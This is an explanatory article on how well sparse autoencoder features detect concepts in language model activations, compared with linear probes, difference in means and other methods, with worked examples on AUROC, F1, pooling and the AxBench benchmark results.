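# How well sparse autoencoder features detect concepts in language model activations, compared with other methods

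## Activations, sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For each piece it has received, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These contain much information about the text, such as whether it mentions baseball, is in French, or asks for something harmful. A concept detector is any function that turns activations into a score for how strongly one such concept is present.

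The long-established way to detect a concept in activations is to collect examples with and without it and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on their activations. Since 2023 researchers have put much effort into an alternative, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into a large set of recurring parts, and researchers hope that many of these parts will be concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of SAEs. Those studies disagree on, among other things, whether SAE features classify text better than simpler methods.

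### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google on which many of the detection experiments run, has 26 layers and holds 2,304 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

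vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

This running sum is the residual stream, a view of the architecture that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is the only channel between layers and the obvious place to look for concepts. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the only-channel claim as a formal proposition. For concept detection, an activation is the value of the residual stream vector for one token at one layer.

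A model's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences that both begin "The bar", one about closing time and the other about metal. At the token "bar", the model has received the same words in both cases, so its activations are identical, and no detector applied to that token can tell whether it means a pub or a metal rod. The words that distinguish the two meanings come some tokens later. Because a detector gives one score per token, classifying a whole text requires pooling the scores.

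### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

Nearly every method compared here relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) express this by writing an activation as the sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is the fixed direction of one concept and each a is how strongly that concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". If the hypothesis holds for a concept, a method can detect that concept by finding its direction and taking the dot product with the activation (multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results).

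Individual neurons often don't correspond to single concepts. In a small one-layer model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*) found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to match a concept. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a representation of this kind, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with different coordinates.

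Elhage and colleagues explain the mixing by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, so one concept's presence looks like a faint presence of others. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

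In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, the activation's dot product is 1 with that concept's direction, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 with each neighbour's, and −0.81 with each of the other two. A rule that sets everything below 0.4 to zero gives the right answer. If two concepts that are not neighbours are present together, each has a dot product of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent concept between them has 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the rule misses both present concepts and reports an absent one. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. It also means that a model may have many more concepts than dimensions, which is why the dictionaries are so large.

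### The sparse autoencoder

Recovering unknown directions from a pile of activations, on the assumption that each activation combines only a few of them, is an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap approximate solution. It takes an activation x, computes a much longer vector z that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the activation from it:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

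x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each column of the matrix W_enc belongs to one feature, that is, one entry of the dictionary. The dot product of x with that column, plus a bias, gives a provisional value, which the activation function σ either passes on or sets to zero. The second line is the decoder, in which each active feature contributes its own row of W_dec in proportion to its value in z. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

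loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The constant λ sets how much error the trainer will accept in return for fewer active features.

Designs differ mostly in σ and the penalty. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A JumpReLU zeroes values below a threshold learned separately for each feature and leaves larger values unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest values for each token and zeroes the others. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a ReLU and penalised the sum of the values in z. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this penalty removes features that should be inactive but also shrinks the values of those that should be active. JumpReLU SAEs can avoid this shrinkage by penalising the number of non-zero values instead.

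Using one feature as a detector requires only its own encoder column w and bias b, which give a token the score σ(x·w + b). TopK SAEs are an exception, because whether a feature stays active depends on the values of all the others. Apart from σ, the score has the form of a linear classifier, and Jørgensen and Hansen accordingly treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. An SAE feature differs from an ordinary probe in how its direction is learned. The loss above rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and does not refer to any concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that whether the features match any particular structure is a separate question. A concept that is rare in the training text, or that contributes little to the reconstruction, may get no feature at all.

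### Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia

The features of a newly trained SAE are numbered but not labeled. Cunningham and colleagues labeled theirs with an automated procedure that has since become common. They gathered passages on which a feature was active, had a language model write a short description, and then had the model use only that description to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. One feature's description, "legal terms and court case references", scored 0.19. The description of another feature, for the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55.

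Few research groups have the compute to train SAEs on every layer of a modern model, so most detection tests use a public set. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Their dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to about a million, and each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Nearly all were trained on activations from the base models, which have not been tuned to follow instructions. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers the Gemma 3 models and uses a changed training method meant to fix flaws in the first suite.

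The labels are published on Neuronpedia, an open-source site founded by Johnny Lin, where features have pages showing the passages that activate them most. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors by the text of their labels. Experimenters who need "the SAE feature for baseball" usually find a candidate there, so their experiment partly measures the quality of the label.

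### Linear probes and difference in means

A linear probe starts from the other end. Someone picks a concept, collects activations x with labels y (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not), and fits a logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(x·w + b)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the labels and is especially large for confident mistakes.

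Difference in means (DiffMean) needs no fitting. Its direction is

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

and the score of a token is again the dot product x·w. Both formulas are in Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that ranks these detectors against SAE features and others.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers per token, and four of them are labelled. The concept is present in (1, 0) and (1, 4) and absent from (0, 0) and (0, 2). The first number tracks the concept exactly. The second tracks something irrelevant that varies a lot and happens to be higher on average in the positive examples. The average is (1, 2) with the concept and (0, 1) without it, so the DiffMean direction, which is the difference between the two, is (1, 1).

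| Activation | Concept present? | DiffMean score, w = (1, 1) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 4) | yes | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | no | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | no | 2 | 0 |

DiffMean ranks the negative example at (0, 2) above the positive one at (1, 0). The irrelevant number has leaked into the direction.

When the two classes are the same size, the probe's first training step is in the DiffMean direction. With all weights at zero, the probe gives every example a probability of one half, so the first step moves w along the sum of the positives minus the sum of the negatives, here (2, 4) − (0, 2) = (2, 2). If that step ends at w = (1, 1), with b still at 0, the worst mistake is the negative example at (0, 2), which gets a probability of 0.88. Correcting it lowers the second weight. The positive example at (1, 0) gets only 0.73, and correcting that raises the first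 weight. The negative example at (0, 0) gets 0.5, but it can change only b, because its activations are all zero. Further training turns w towards (1, 0), the last column of the table. With w = (10, 0) and b = −5, the probabilities are 0.993 for both positives and 0.007 for both negatives. Larger weights would always lower the loss further, so in practice people penalize the size of w or stop training early, and the direction settles somewhere between (1, 1) and (1, 0).

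Whether the probe or DiffMean does better depends on the data and has to be tested. The example has four points in two dimensions, while a real test may have a hundred or so texts and thousands of dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a probe can almost always separate its training examples perfectly, whatever the labels, but many of the directions that do so will fail on new text. DiffMean can't overfit by searching for such a direction, because the two class means fix the direction it uses.

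SAEs and these methods are trained with different information, which affects every comparison between them. An SAE is trained in one long run without labels, and people name its features afterwards. Anyone can then browse those features, including for concepts nobody had thought to look for. A probe or a DiffMean direction requires someone to name the concept and find examples of it first, but it is then fitted to the same task it is tested on. Wu and colleagues add that a supervised dictionary can take on a new concept at any time without retraining the old ones. So when a probe beats an SAE feature, the SAE may have failed to learn the concept, or the experimenter may have picked the wrong feature because of a misleading label.

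### Why SAE features looked like good detectors

Early results were encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues found their features easier to describe than individual coordinates, random directions or the output of two standard statistical decompositions, although the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a good dictionary would make it possible to monitor a network for a specific feature. One of their features responded mainly to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. The neuron that matched this feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet,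 a commercial model, and found a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Many features responded to the same concept across languages, and even in images, though the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception or to security flaws in code, which suggested that they could serve as detectors, though the team warned against reading much into the existence of such features. Most of this evidence concerns what is in the text when a feature is active, but a detector must also be active whenever the concept is present. Even the Arabic feature sometimes failed to meet this requirement. In the examples Bricken and colleagues inspected, it was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature was active instead.

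## From token scores to an AUROC

An experimenter can test whether a detector works despite gaps like the one at "al-" by scoring whole texts. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one score for the text. For "She hit a homer", a baseball feature might give 0, 1.2, 0 and 6.5. Taking the maximum gives a text score of 6.5, and taking the mean gives 1.9. Each text also has a yes/no label, either from a person or from a language model that wrote the text on request. The experimenter measures how well the pooled scores agree with these labels.

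### AUROC and its tie rule

The usual measure of agreement is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Its definition is simpler than its name. Pick one text with the concept and one without it, at random:

AUROC = P(positive scores above negative) + ½ · P(tie)

Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, write the AUROC as an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative. A pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the two scores are equal and 0 otherwise. A perfect detector gets 1. Random scores get 0.5 on average, and a detector that gives every text the same score gets exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

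To turn scores into decisions, we choose a threshold and call every text above it positive. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of positive texts above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negative texts above it. The curve in the name plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest and both rates rise from 0 to 1. The area under the curve equals the pairwise probability above. When positive and negative texts share a score, they cross the threshold together and the curve moves diagonally. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on predicting where species live, describes this effect. Such ties are uncommon in its field, where most scores are continuous, but common with SAE features, because a feature is exactly zero on most texts.

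### A precise feature with a low score

Suppose a feature is active on 40% of positive texts, always more strongly than on any negative text. It is also active on 2% of negative texts, and it is exactly zero on everything else. Pair a random positive with a random negative:

- With probability 0.40 the feature is active on the positive text, which then outscores any negative.
- With probability 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588 both texts score zero and tie.
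- With probability 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012 only the negative is active, and it wins.

AUROC = 0.40 + ½ × 0.588 = 0.694

Calculating the area under the ROC curve gives the same answer. The curve rises straight up to a true positive rate of 0.40, moves right to a false positive rate of 0.02, and then runs in a straight line to the top right corner. The area is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × (0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.694.

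A sparse feature can be precise and still have a low AUROC. This feature scores only 0.694, but in a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the concept is present in 95% of the texts on which the feature is active. The score is low almost entirely because of the texts on which the feature is zero. A positive and a negative text that both score zero are tied, and each tie counts as half a win.

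Wu and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.695 for SAE features chosen by their labels. The example shows only one way to get such a score. A feature that is active on many of the wrong texts could also get one. The mean would also be 0.695 if 39% of the features were perfect and the rest were no better than chance. Telling these cases apart requires the scores for each concept.

The number of ties also depends on whether the experimenter reads the score before or after the activation function σ, which sets small values to zero. Before σ, every token has a distinct value x·w + b. If those values carry no information about the concept on texts where the feature is inactive, using them leaves the expected AUROC at 0.694. If they rank the positive text higher in 80% of the previously tied pairs, the AUROC rises to 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.588 = 0.870. A linear probe always keeps these small differences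 because nothing sets its scores to zero.

### Precision, base rates, F1 and AUPRC

Precision is the share of texts above the threshold that really contain the concept. Unlike the true and false positive rates, it depends on the base rate. With a base rate of π, a true positive rate of TPR and a false positive rate of FPR,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

For the example feature, with the threshold at zero, precision is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95% when half the texts are positive and 0.004/(0.004 + 0.0198) ≈ 17% when 1% are positive. Precision falls even though the feature is the same, because there are now 99 negative texts for each positive one, and a 2% false positive rate on 99 texts gives about two false alarms.

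F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. It needs a threshold, and the choice matters a good deal:

| Call a text positive if its score is | Recall | False positive rate | F1, base rate 50% | F1, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above that of every negative | 0.40 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| above zero | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
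| anything at all | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

On balanced data, the useless rule in the last row gets the best F1. An F1 of 0.67 therefore means little when half the texts are positive, although it would be impressive if only 1% were. Wu and colleagues report F1 at both base rates, choosing the threshold that maximises F1 in each case. They create the rarer setting by adding 3,600 negative texts per concept.

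AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't require choosing a single threshold. Random scores get an AUPRC of roughly the base rate. The example feature reaches a recall of 0.40 at a precision of 1, but reaching the remaining 0.60 requires accepting every text, which lowers precision to the base rate. Its AUPRC is therefore 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70 on balanced data and 0.406 at a base rate of 1%, where random scores would get about 0.01.

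AUROC is 0.694 in both settings because it always compares one positive with one negative, so the base rate doesn't affect it. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, a study of methods that predict the effects of genetic variants, lists this insensitivity among the measure's useful properties. This insensitivity makes results from different datasets easier to compare, but it also hides a particular kind of error when concepts are rare.

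Suppose 1% of texts mention baseball, and a feature activates at the same strength on all of them and on as many texts about other sports, but on nothing else. Half the texts it activates on are false positives, so its precision is 50% and its F1 is 0.67. Yet these false positives are only about 1% of all negatives, so a baseball text ties with a random negative about 1% of the time and outscores it otherwise, which gives an AUROC of 0.995.

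Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for this kind of insensitivity. They paired neurons and other units of image and language models with their best-matching concepts, then deleted half of each concept's labels at random. This should lower the score, since the unit is now active on many inputs without the label. When they used the unit to predict the concept, as a detector does, AUROC fell by more than a thousandth of its range for only 53% of the units, well short of the 90% pass mark. F1 fell by that much for 94%, and it also passed a second test that added false labels instead. AUPRC used in the same direction passed both tests on real units but narrowly missed the pass mark on simulated ones, where it failed only on perfectly balanced data. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most failures to rare concepts and note that SAE training is designed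 to make features rare. They advise against relying on AUROC alone.

### Maximum, mean or last token

All these measures start from pooled scores, and each pooling rule favours a different kind of concept. Suppose a feature scores 6 on the only mention of baseball in a 100-token text and 0 on the other tokens. In a text about athletics of the same length, it scores 1 on ten tokens and 0 on the rest. The baseball text ranks higher by maximum score (6 to 1) but lower by mean score (0.06 to 0.10). If neither text ends on a relevant word, last-token pooling gives both a score of zero.

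The maximum suits concepts that a word or two can identify, such as a name. However, one stray activation can determine the score, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. If a feature has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly active on each token, independently of the others, then 2% of 20-token texts contain a false activation, compared with 39% of 500-token texts. The mean suits concepts spread over the whole text, such as its language or tone, but dilutes brief mentions. Last-token pooling uses the only token whose activation can depend on the entire text. It favours properties that the model carries forward to the end, and works badly for features that are active only on the relevant word.

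Wu and colleagues describe two rules, the maximum where they define the task and the mean where they report the results. The choice matters less for an SAE feature than for a probe. An SAE feature's values are never negative, so its maximum and mean are zero on exactly the same texts. Switching rules leaves those texts tied and can reorder only the texts on which the feature is active. A probe scores every token, so switching can reorder all the texts.

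### The strongest few activations

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares pooling rules directly. Its main tests use six datasets. In some, people marked where each concept occurs, and in the others, the marked passage is surrounded by added neutral text. The three image datasets are COCO (everyday scenes), Pascal (objects and their parts) and OpenSurfaces (materials such as wood or fabric). For these, a token is a small patch of the picture. The three text datasets are PERSUADE (school essays, marked for counterclaims and rebuttals), El Capitan (reviews of an Apple operating system) and GoEmotions (Reddit comments labelled by emotion). The team computed concept directions in several ways, chose the layer and threshold for each concept on validation data, and reported F1 on separate test data.

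Most tokens inside a marked passage or region were poor evidence of the concept. On OpenSurfaces, even at the best layer, only about 40% of them scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. But most images with the concept had at least one token above that level. Detection usually worked best with a threshold so high that only the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens passed it. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators, and looking for at least one of them amounts to maximum pooling with a high threshold.

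With linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a Meta model that takes text and images, the maximum gave the best F1 on all six datasets. On COCO it reached 0.83, against 0.67 for the mean and 0.36 for the last token. On GoEmotions the figures were 0.45, 0.28 and 0.21. Across models and types of direction, the maximum came first in 47 of 48 comparisons. On an additional dataset of sarcastic posts, however, it led in only one of eight. The team suspects that the way they generated this data introduced artefacts, though sarcasm may also depend more on a whole passage than on any one word.

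Goldberg and colleagues explain this through attention. If an attention head both responds to a concept's direction and writes along it, a token that already scores high draws mostly on other high-scoring tokens, so its score rises more than the rest. They prove that, in a simplified model of such a head, the gap between any two tokens' scores grows at each layer by a factor of 1 + λγV. Here γ is how strongly the concept steers attention, λ is how strongly the head writes it back, and V is the attention-weighted variance of the scores. When a few scores already stand out above the others, the gaps at the top grow fastest. To test this in real models, they removed the heads most aligned with each concept. This narrowed the gap between top and typical tokens more than removing heads in random order did, for 80 of 83 pairs of concept and model.

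SAE features behaved differently. The team matched each concept to the SAE feature with the highest F1 on validation data. The image SAE was trained on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space, and the team tested other directions on CLIP too. With maximum pooling, the F1 scores were:

| Direction on CLIP | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
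| Average of positive examples | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Centre of a k-means cluster | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained to recognise a cluster | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| SAE feature | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

K-means groups similar activations without using concept labels, so the lack of labels during training can't by itself explain the SAE's last place. The comparison is uneven, though, because the other methods could use the best of six layers for each concept and learned their directions from the benchmark's own training images, while the SAE was pretrained on a single layer. It also used an image model. For text, the SAE features scored 0.43 on PERSUADE, 0.63 on El Capitan and 0.39 on GoEmotions, but those SAEs were trained for Gemma, and the team tested the other directions on Llama and Qwen, so any difference in scores could come from the method or the model. The PERSUADE score is still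 weak, since picking a token at random gave 0.40.

For SAE features, the maximum did no better than the mean, with 0.578 against 0.579 on COCO and 0.631 for both on El Capitan. F1 also changed little as Goldberg and colleagues varied the share of tokens allowed past the threshold. They suggest that the sparsity penalty is responsible. It suppresses weak activations and shrinks the surviving ones, which may reduce the contrast between the strongest and the moderate activations and make the tail that maximum pooling relies on less distinct. This is a conjecture, since they used ready-made SAEs and did not vary the penalty. Shrinkage should matter less for JumpReLU SAEs, which can avoid it. The two pooling rules may also agree simply because a feature that is zero on nearly every token has a mean that depends on the same few values as its maximum.

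### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Gneiting and Walz conclude that it measures a detector's potential to predict, and that judging its actual value in use requires other methods. Someone who deploys a detector has to choose a threshold before seeing the new texts, and a good ordering doesn't determine what that threshold should be. A threshold that worked on short chat messages may produce many false alarms on long documents, even if the detector orders the texts within each group equally well.

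AUROC also does not test calibration, which is whether a score of 0.9 means that the concept is present 90% of the time. Suppose a probe is well calibrated on balanced data, so that at a score of 0.9 the odds are 9 to 1 that the concept is present. If the base rate then drops to 1% and nothing else changes, the odds fall by a factor of 99 and the true probability is about 8%. The probe still outputs 0.9, and its AUROC is unchanged.

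For a working monitor, the most serious limitation of AUROC is that it barely reflects performance at very low false positive rates. If a monitor reads a million messages a day and 100 of them are harmful, a false positive rate of 2% produces about 20,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% still produces about 1,000. Only the far left edge of the ROC curve matters here, and it makes up a tiny part of the area under the curve.

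The ranking of two detectors can even reverse at low false positive rates. For example, a detector's scores could form two bell curves of equal width, one for positives and one for negatives, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.94. At a false positive rate of 2%, this detector finds 56% of the positives, while the sparse feature from the worked example finds 40%. At 0.1%, it finds only 19%, but the sparse feature still finds 40% because its threshold can be set above the scores of all the negatives. The example assumes this separation, and a real feature may have negatives among its strongest activations.

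Measuring performance at low false positive rates requires many negative texts. Wu and colleagues compute AUROC on about 72 texts per concept. If half are negative, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of nearly 3%. Even with 1,000 negatives, a detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.1% would produce one false alarm on average, and often none.

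## AxBench: twelve methods on 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues released AxBench, the first benchmark to compare these methods directly, in January 2025 and presented it at ICML that July. It tests twelve detectors on the same concepts, texts and model layers, and tests steering separately. On detection, SAE features chosen by their labels did much worse than difference in means and linear probes, and Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs "are not competitive". How widely that conclusion applies depends a good deal on where the texts came from.

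### From a feature label to a test set

AxBench tests detectors at four sites in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. For each site, Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from the published labels of a Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. Typical labels are "references to debugging processes and tools" and "biographical information about a person".

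Most of the texts come from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Suppose the label is "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". The pipeline would handle it like this:

1. GPT-4o mini assigns the concept to one of three genres: text, code or mathematics. The bridge goes under text.
2. For the positive examples, the pipeline draws instructions of that genre from a pool, for instance a request to suggest a day out. GPT-4o mini writes replies that work in the bridge.
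3. For the ordinary negatives, the pipeline draws instructions from all three genres, and the Gemma model under test answers them with no concept to include. All concepts share these negatives, which saves money.
4. For the hard negatives, GPT-4o mini lists words related to the concept, keeps those with several meanings, and picks a meaning that has nothing to do with the concept. It then writes a reply using the word in that sense. "Bridge" might produce a text about dental work.

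Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. The hard negatives appear only in the test. A probe for the bridge therefore trains on replies about the bridge and replies on arbitrary topics, but in the test it must also rank texts about the bridge above texts about dental bridges.

With 36 positives and 36 ordinary negatives, the AUROC for the bridge is calculated from 1,296 pairs of texts, plus the pairs that involve hard negatives. A method's result for a site is its average AUROC over the 500 concepts.

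### How the detectors work

Eight of the twelve methods score a token by taking the dot product of its activation with a single direction. They differ mainly in how they find the direction. DiffMean and the linear probe work as described earlier, using the 144 training texts.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the positive texts. It subtracts the average positive activation h̄ from each positive activation h and finds the direction along which the results vary most:

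w = the unit vector that maximises Σ ((h − h̄) · w)²

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) also uses only positives. It pairs their activations at random, scales each difference to length one, and takes the top principal component of these differences:

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

Both methods subtract out whatever all the positive activations share, which is supposed to be the concept. In the earlier four-point example, the positives were (1, 0) and (1, 4), so PCA and LAT both find the direction (0, 1), which is the irrelevant second number. That direction gives an AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.75 for DiffMean and 1 for the direction (1, 0). The problem is less severe with real texts. Most tokens in a text that mentions the bridge have nothing to do with it, so the few that do can still add some variation along the concept's direction.

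A supervised steering vector (SSV) comes from training for a different job. Wu and colleagues add a vector w to every token's activation,

hᵢ → hᵢ + w

and adjust w to make the model more likely to write the positive replies. They then reuse w as a detection direction, although nothing in this training involves telling positive texts from negative ones.

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, is the team's own method and trains one direction for both jobs. It first gives each token a score that can't be negative:

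aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

It then adds w to every token's activation, in proportion to the average of the k highest scores in the text:

hᵢ → hᵢ + (average of the k largest a) · w

Training minimises

loss = −log P(reply) + λ · (sum of all the other a)

Suppose k is 2 and four tokens score 0.3, 1.2, 0 and 6.5. The mean of the two highest scores is 3.85, so every token's activation moves by 3.85w. The other two scores add up to 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3λ. The first term of the loss favours a direction that helps the model write the reply when the scores are high, and the second pushes most tokens' scores towards zero. Like an SAE feature, the resulting direction is active on few tokens, but someone chose its concept in advance.

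Wu and colleagues' plain SAE entry uses the feature whose label supplied the concept. SAE-A ignores that label and chooses a feature using the training texts. It takes each feature's maximum activation over the tokens of each text, computes the feature's AUROC from those maximums, and keeps the feature with the highest AUROC. For the bridge, it could choose a feature for San Francisco or travel advice if that feature separates the training texts better than the labeled one does.

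The other four methods work differently. The bag-of-words baseline splits a text at the spaces, counts the words and fits a logistic regression to the counts:

P(concept present) = sigmoid(Σ (weight of word v × count of word v) + b)

A penalty on large weights limits overfitting. Neither this method nor prompting uses Gemma's activations. In prompting, GPT-4o mini reads the text and the label and rates the concept's presence from 0 to 2. A scale this coarse produces many ties. If GPT-4o mini gave a 2 to every positive text and to 14% of the negatives, and lower ratings to the rest, its AUROC would be 0.93.

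The two gradient methods train a small classifier on the model's final layer and then work backwards to see how much each token's activation at the tested layer contributed to the classifier's output f. Input × gradient multiplies each number in the activation by the slope of f with respect to that number and adds up the products:

score of token i = Σⱼ hᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂hᵢⱼ

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the actual activation with the average slope along a path from a baseline activation to the actual one.

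### The detection results

Wu and colleagues report these mean AUROCs:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
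| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| SSV | 0.912 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 |
| Input × gradient | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 |

Seven methods average between 0.91 and 0.94, and the other five average 0.71 or less. Paired t-tests, which compare two methods concept by concept, showed no significant difference at the 5% level among DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1. Prompting, SAE-A and SSV were close behind and significantly better than the weaker methods. The benchmark therefore shows a large gap between the SAE feature chosen by its label and both DiffMean and the probe, but it doesn't settle whether the probe beats DiffMean.

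DiffMean's top ranking is surprising because the method involves no fitting and an irrelevant number can leak into its direction. Such leakage may do little damage here because the negatives cover many subjects, so an accidental difference between the two classes in one subject tends to average out.

Input × gradient has an AUROC far below 0.5, so it tends to score texts without the concept higher than texts with it. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.754, better than the SAE feature's. The attributions evidently carry information about the concept, but a high attribution doesn't mean that the concept is present.

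Scores are hard to compare across columns because each site has its own 500 concepts. Prompting and bag of words don't depend on the layer, yet their scores still range from 0.910 to 0.943 and from 0.904 to 0.931. A difference of 0.03 between two sites may therefore come from the concepts rather than the activations. ReFT-r1's drop at layer 31 of the 9B model and the plain SAE's deficit on the same model are both much larger than that.

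### The test with 1% positives

In the standard test, half of the texts contain the concept, a much higher share than in natural text. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 extra texts without the concept for each text that contains it. The AxBench code includes this version as a separate mode.

The F1 scores put the methods in much the same order as on balanced data, though LAT and PCA did much worse relative to the other methods. The SAE features still did poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on AUROC alone, but F1, which passed their checks, supports the AUROC ranking here. The result is also evidence against explaining the SAE's AUROC of 0.695 by features that are precise but miss many positives. A feature that is active on 40% of the positives, always more strongly than on any negative, has an AUROC of about 0.69. Its best F1 at a 1% base rate is 0.57,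 which many detectors with higher AUROCs wouldn't match. If most of the SAE features were of this kind, they should have ranked higher when positives became rare.

### How much of the task is vocabulary

The bag-of-words classifier scores 0.914 in the table. It only counts words and has no access to a language model's activations, yet it nearly matches the best SAE feature that a search through the dictionary can find. At layer 20 of the 2B model, it beats both SAE-A and prompting.

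The baseline can detect many concepts from the words that usually accompany them. GPT-4o mini, when told to work the Golden Gate Bridge into a reply, will usually write "Golden Gate Bridge". The hard negative about dentistry contains "bridge" but probably not "Golden", so a weight on "Golden" can separate it from the positive examples. Wu and colleagues say that the baseline exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. They also note that automatically generated feature labels lean towards single-token concepts and miss more abstract ones, which makes the concepts easier to detect from individual words.

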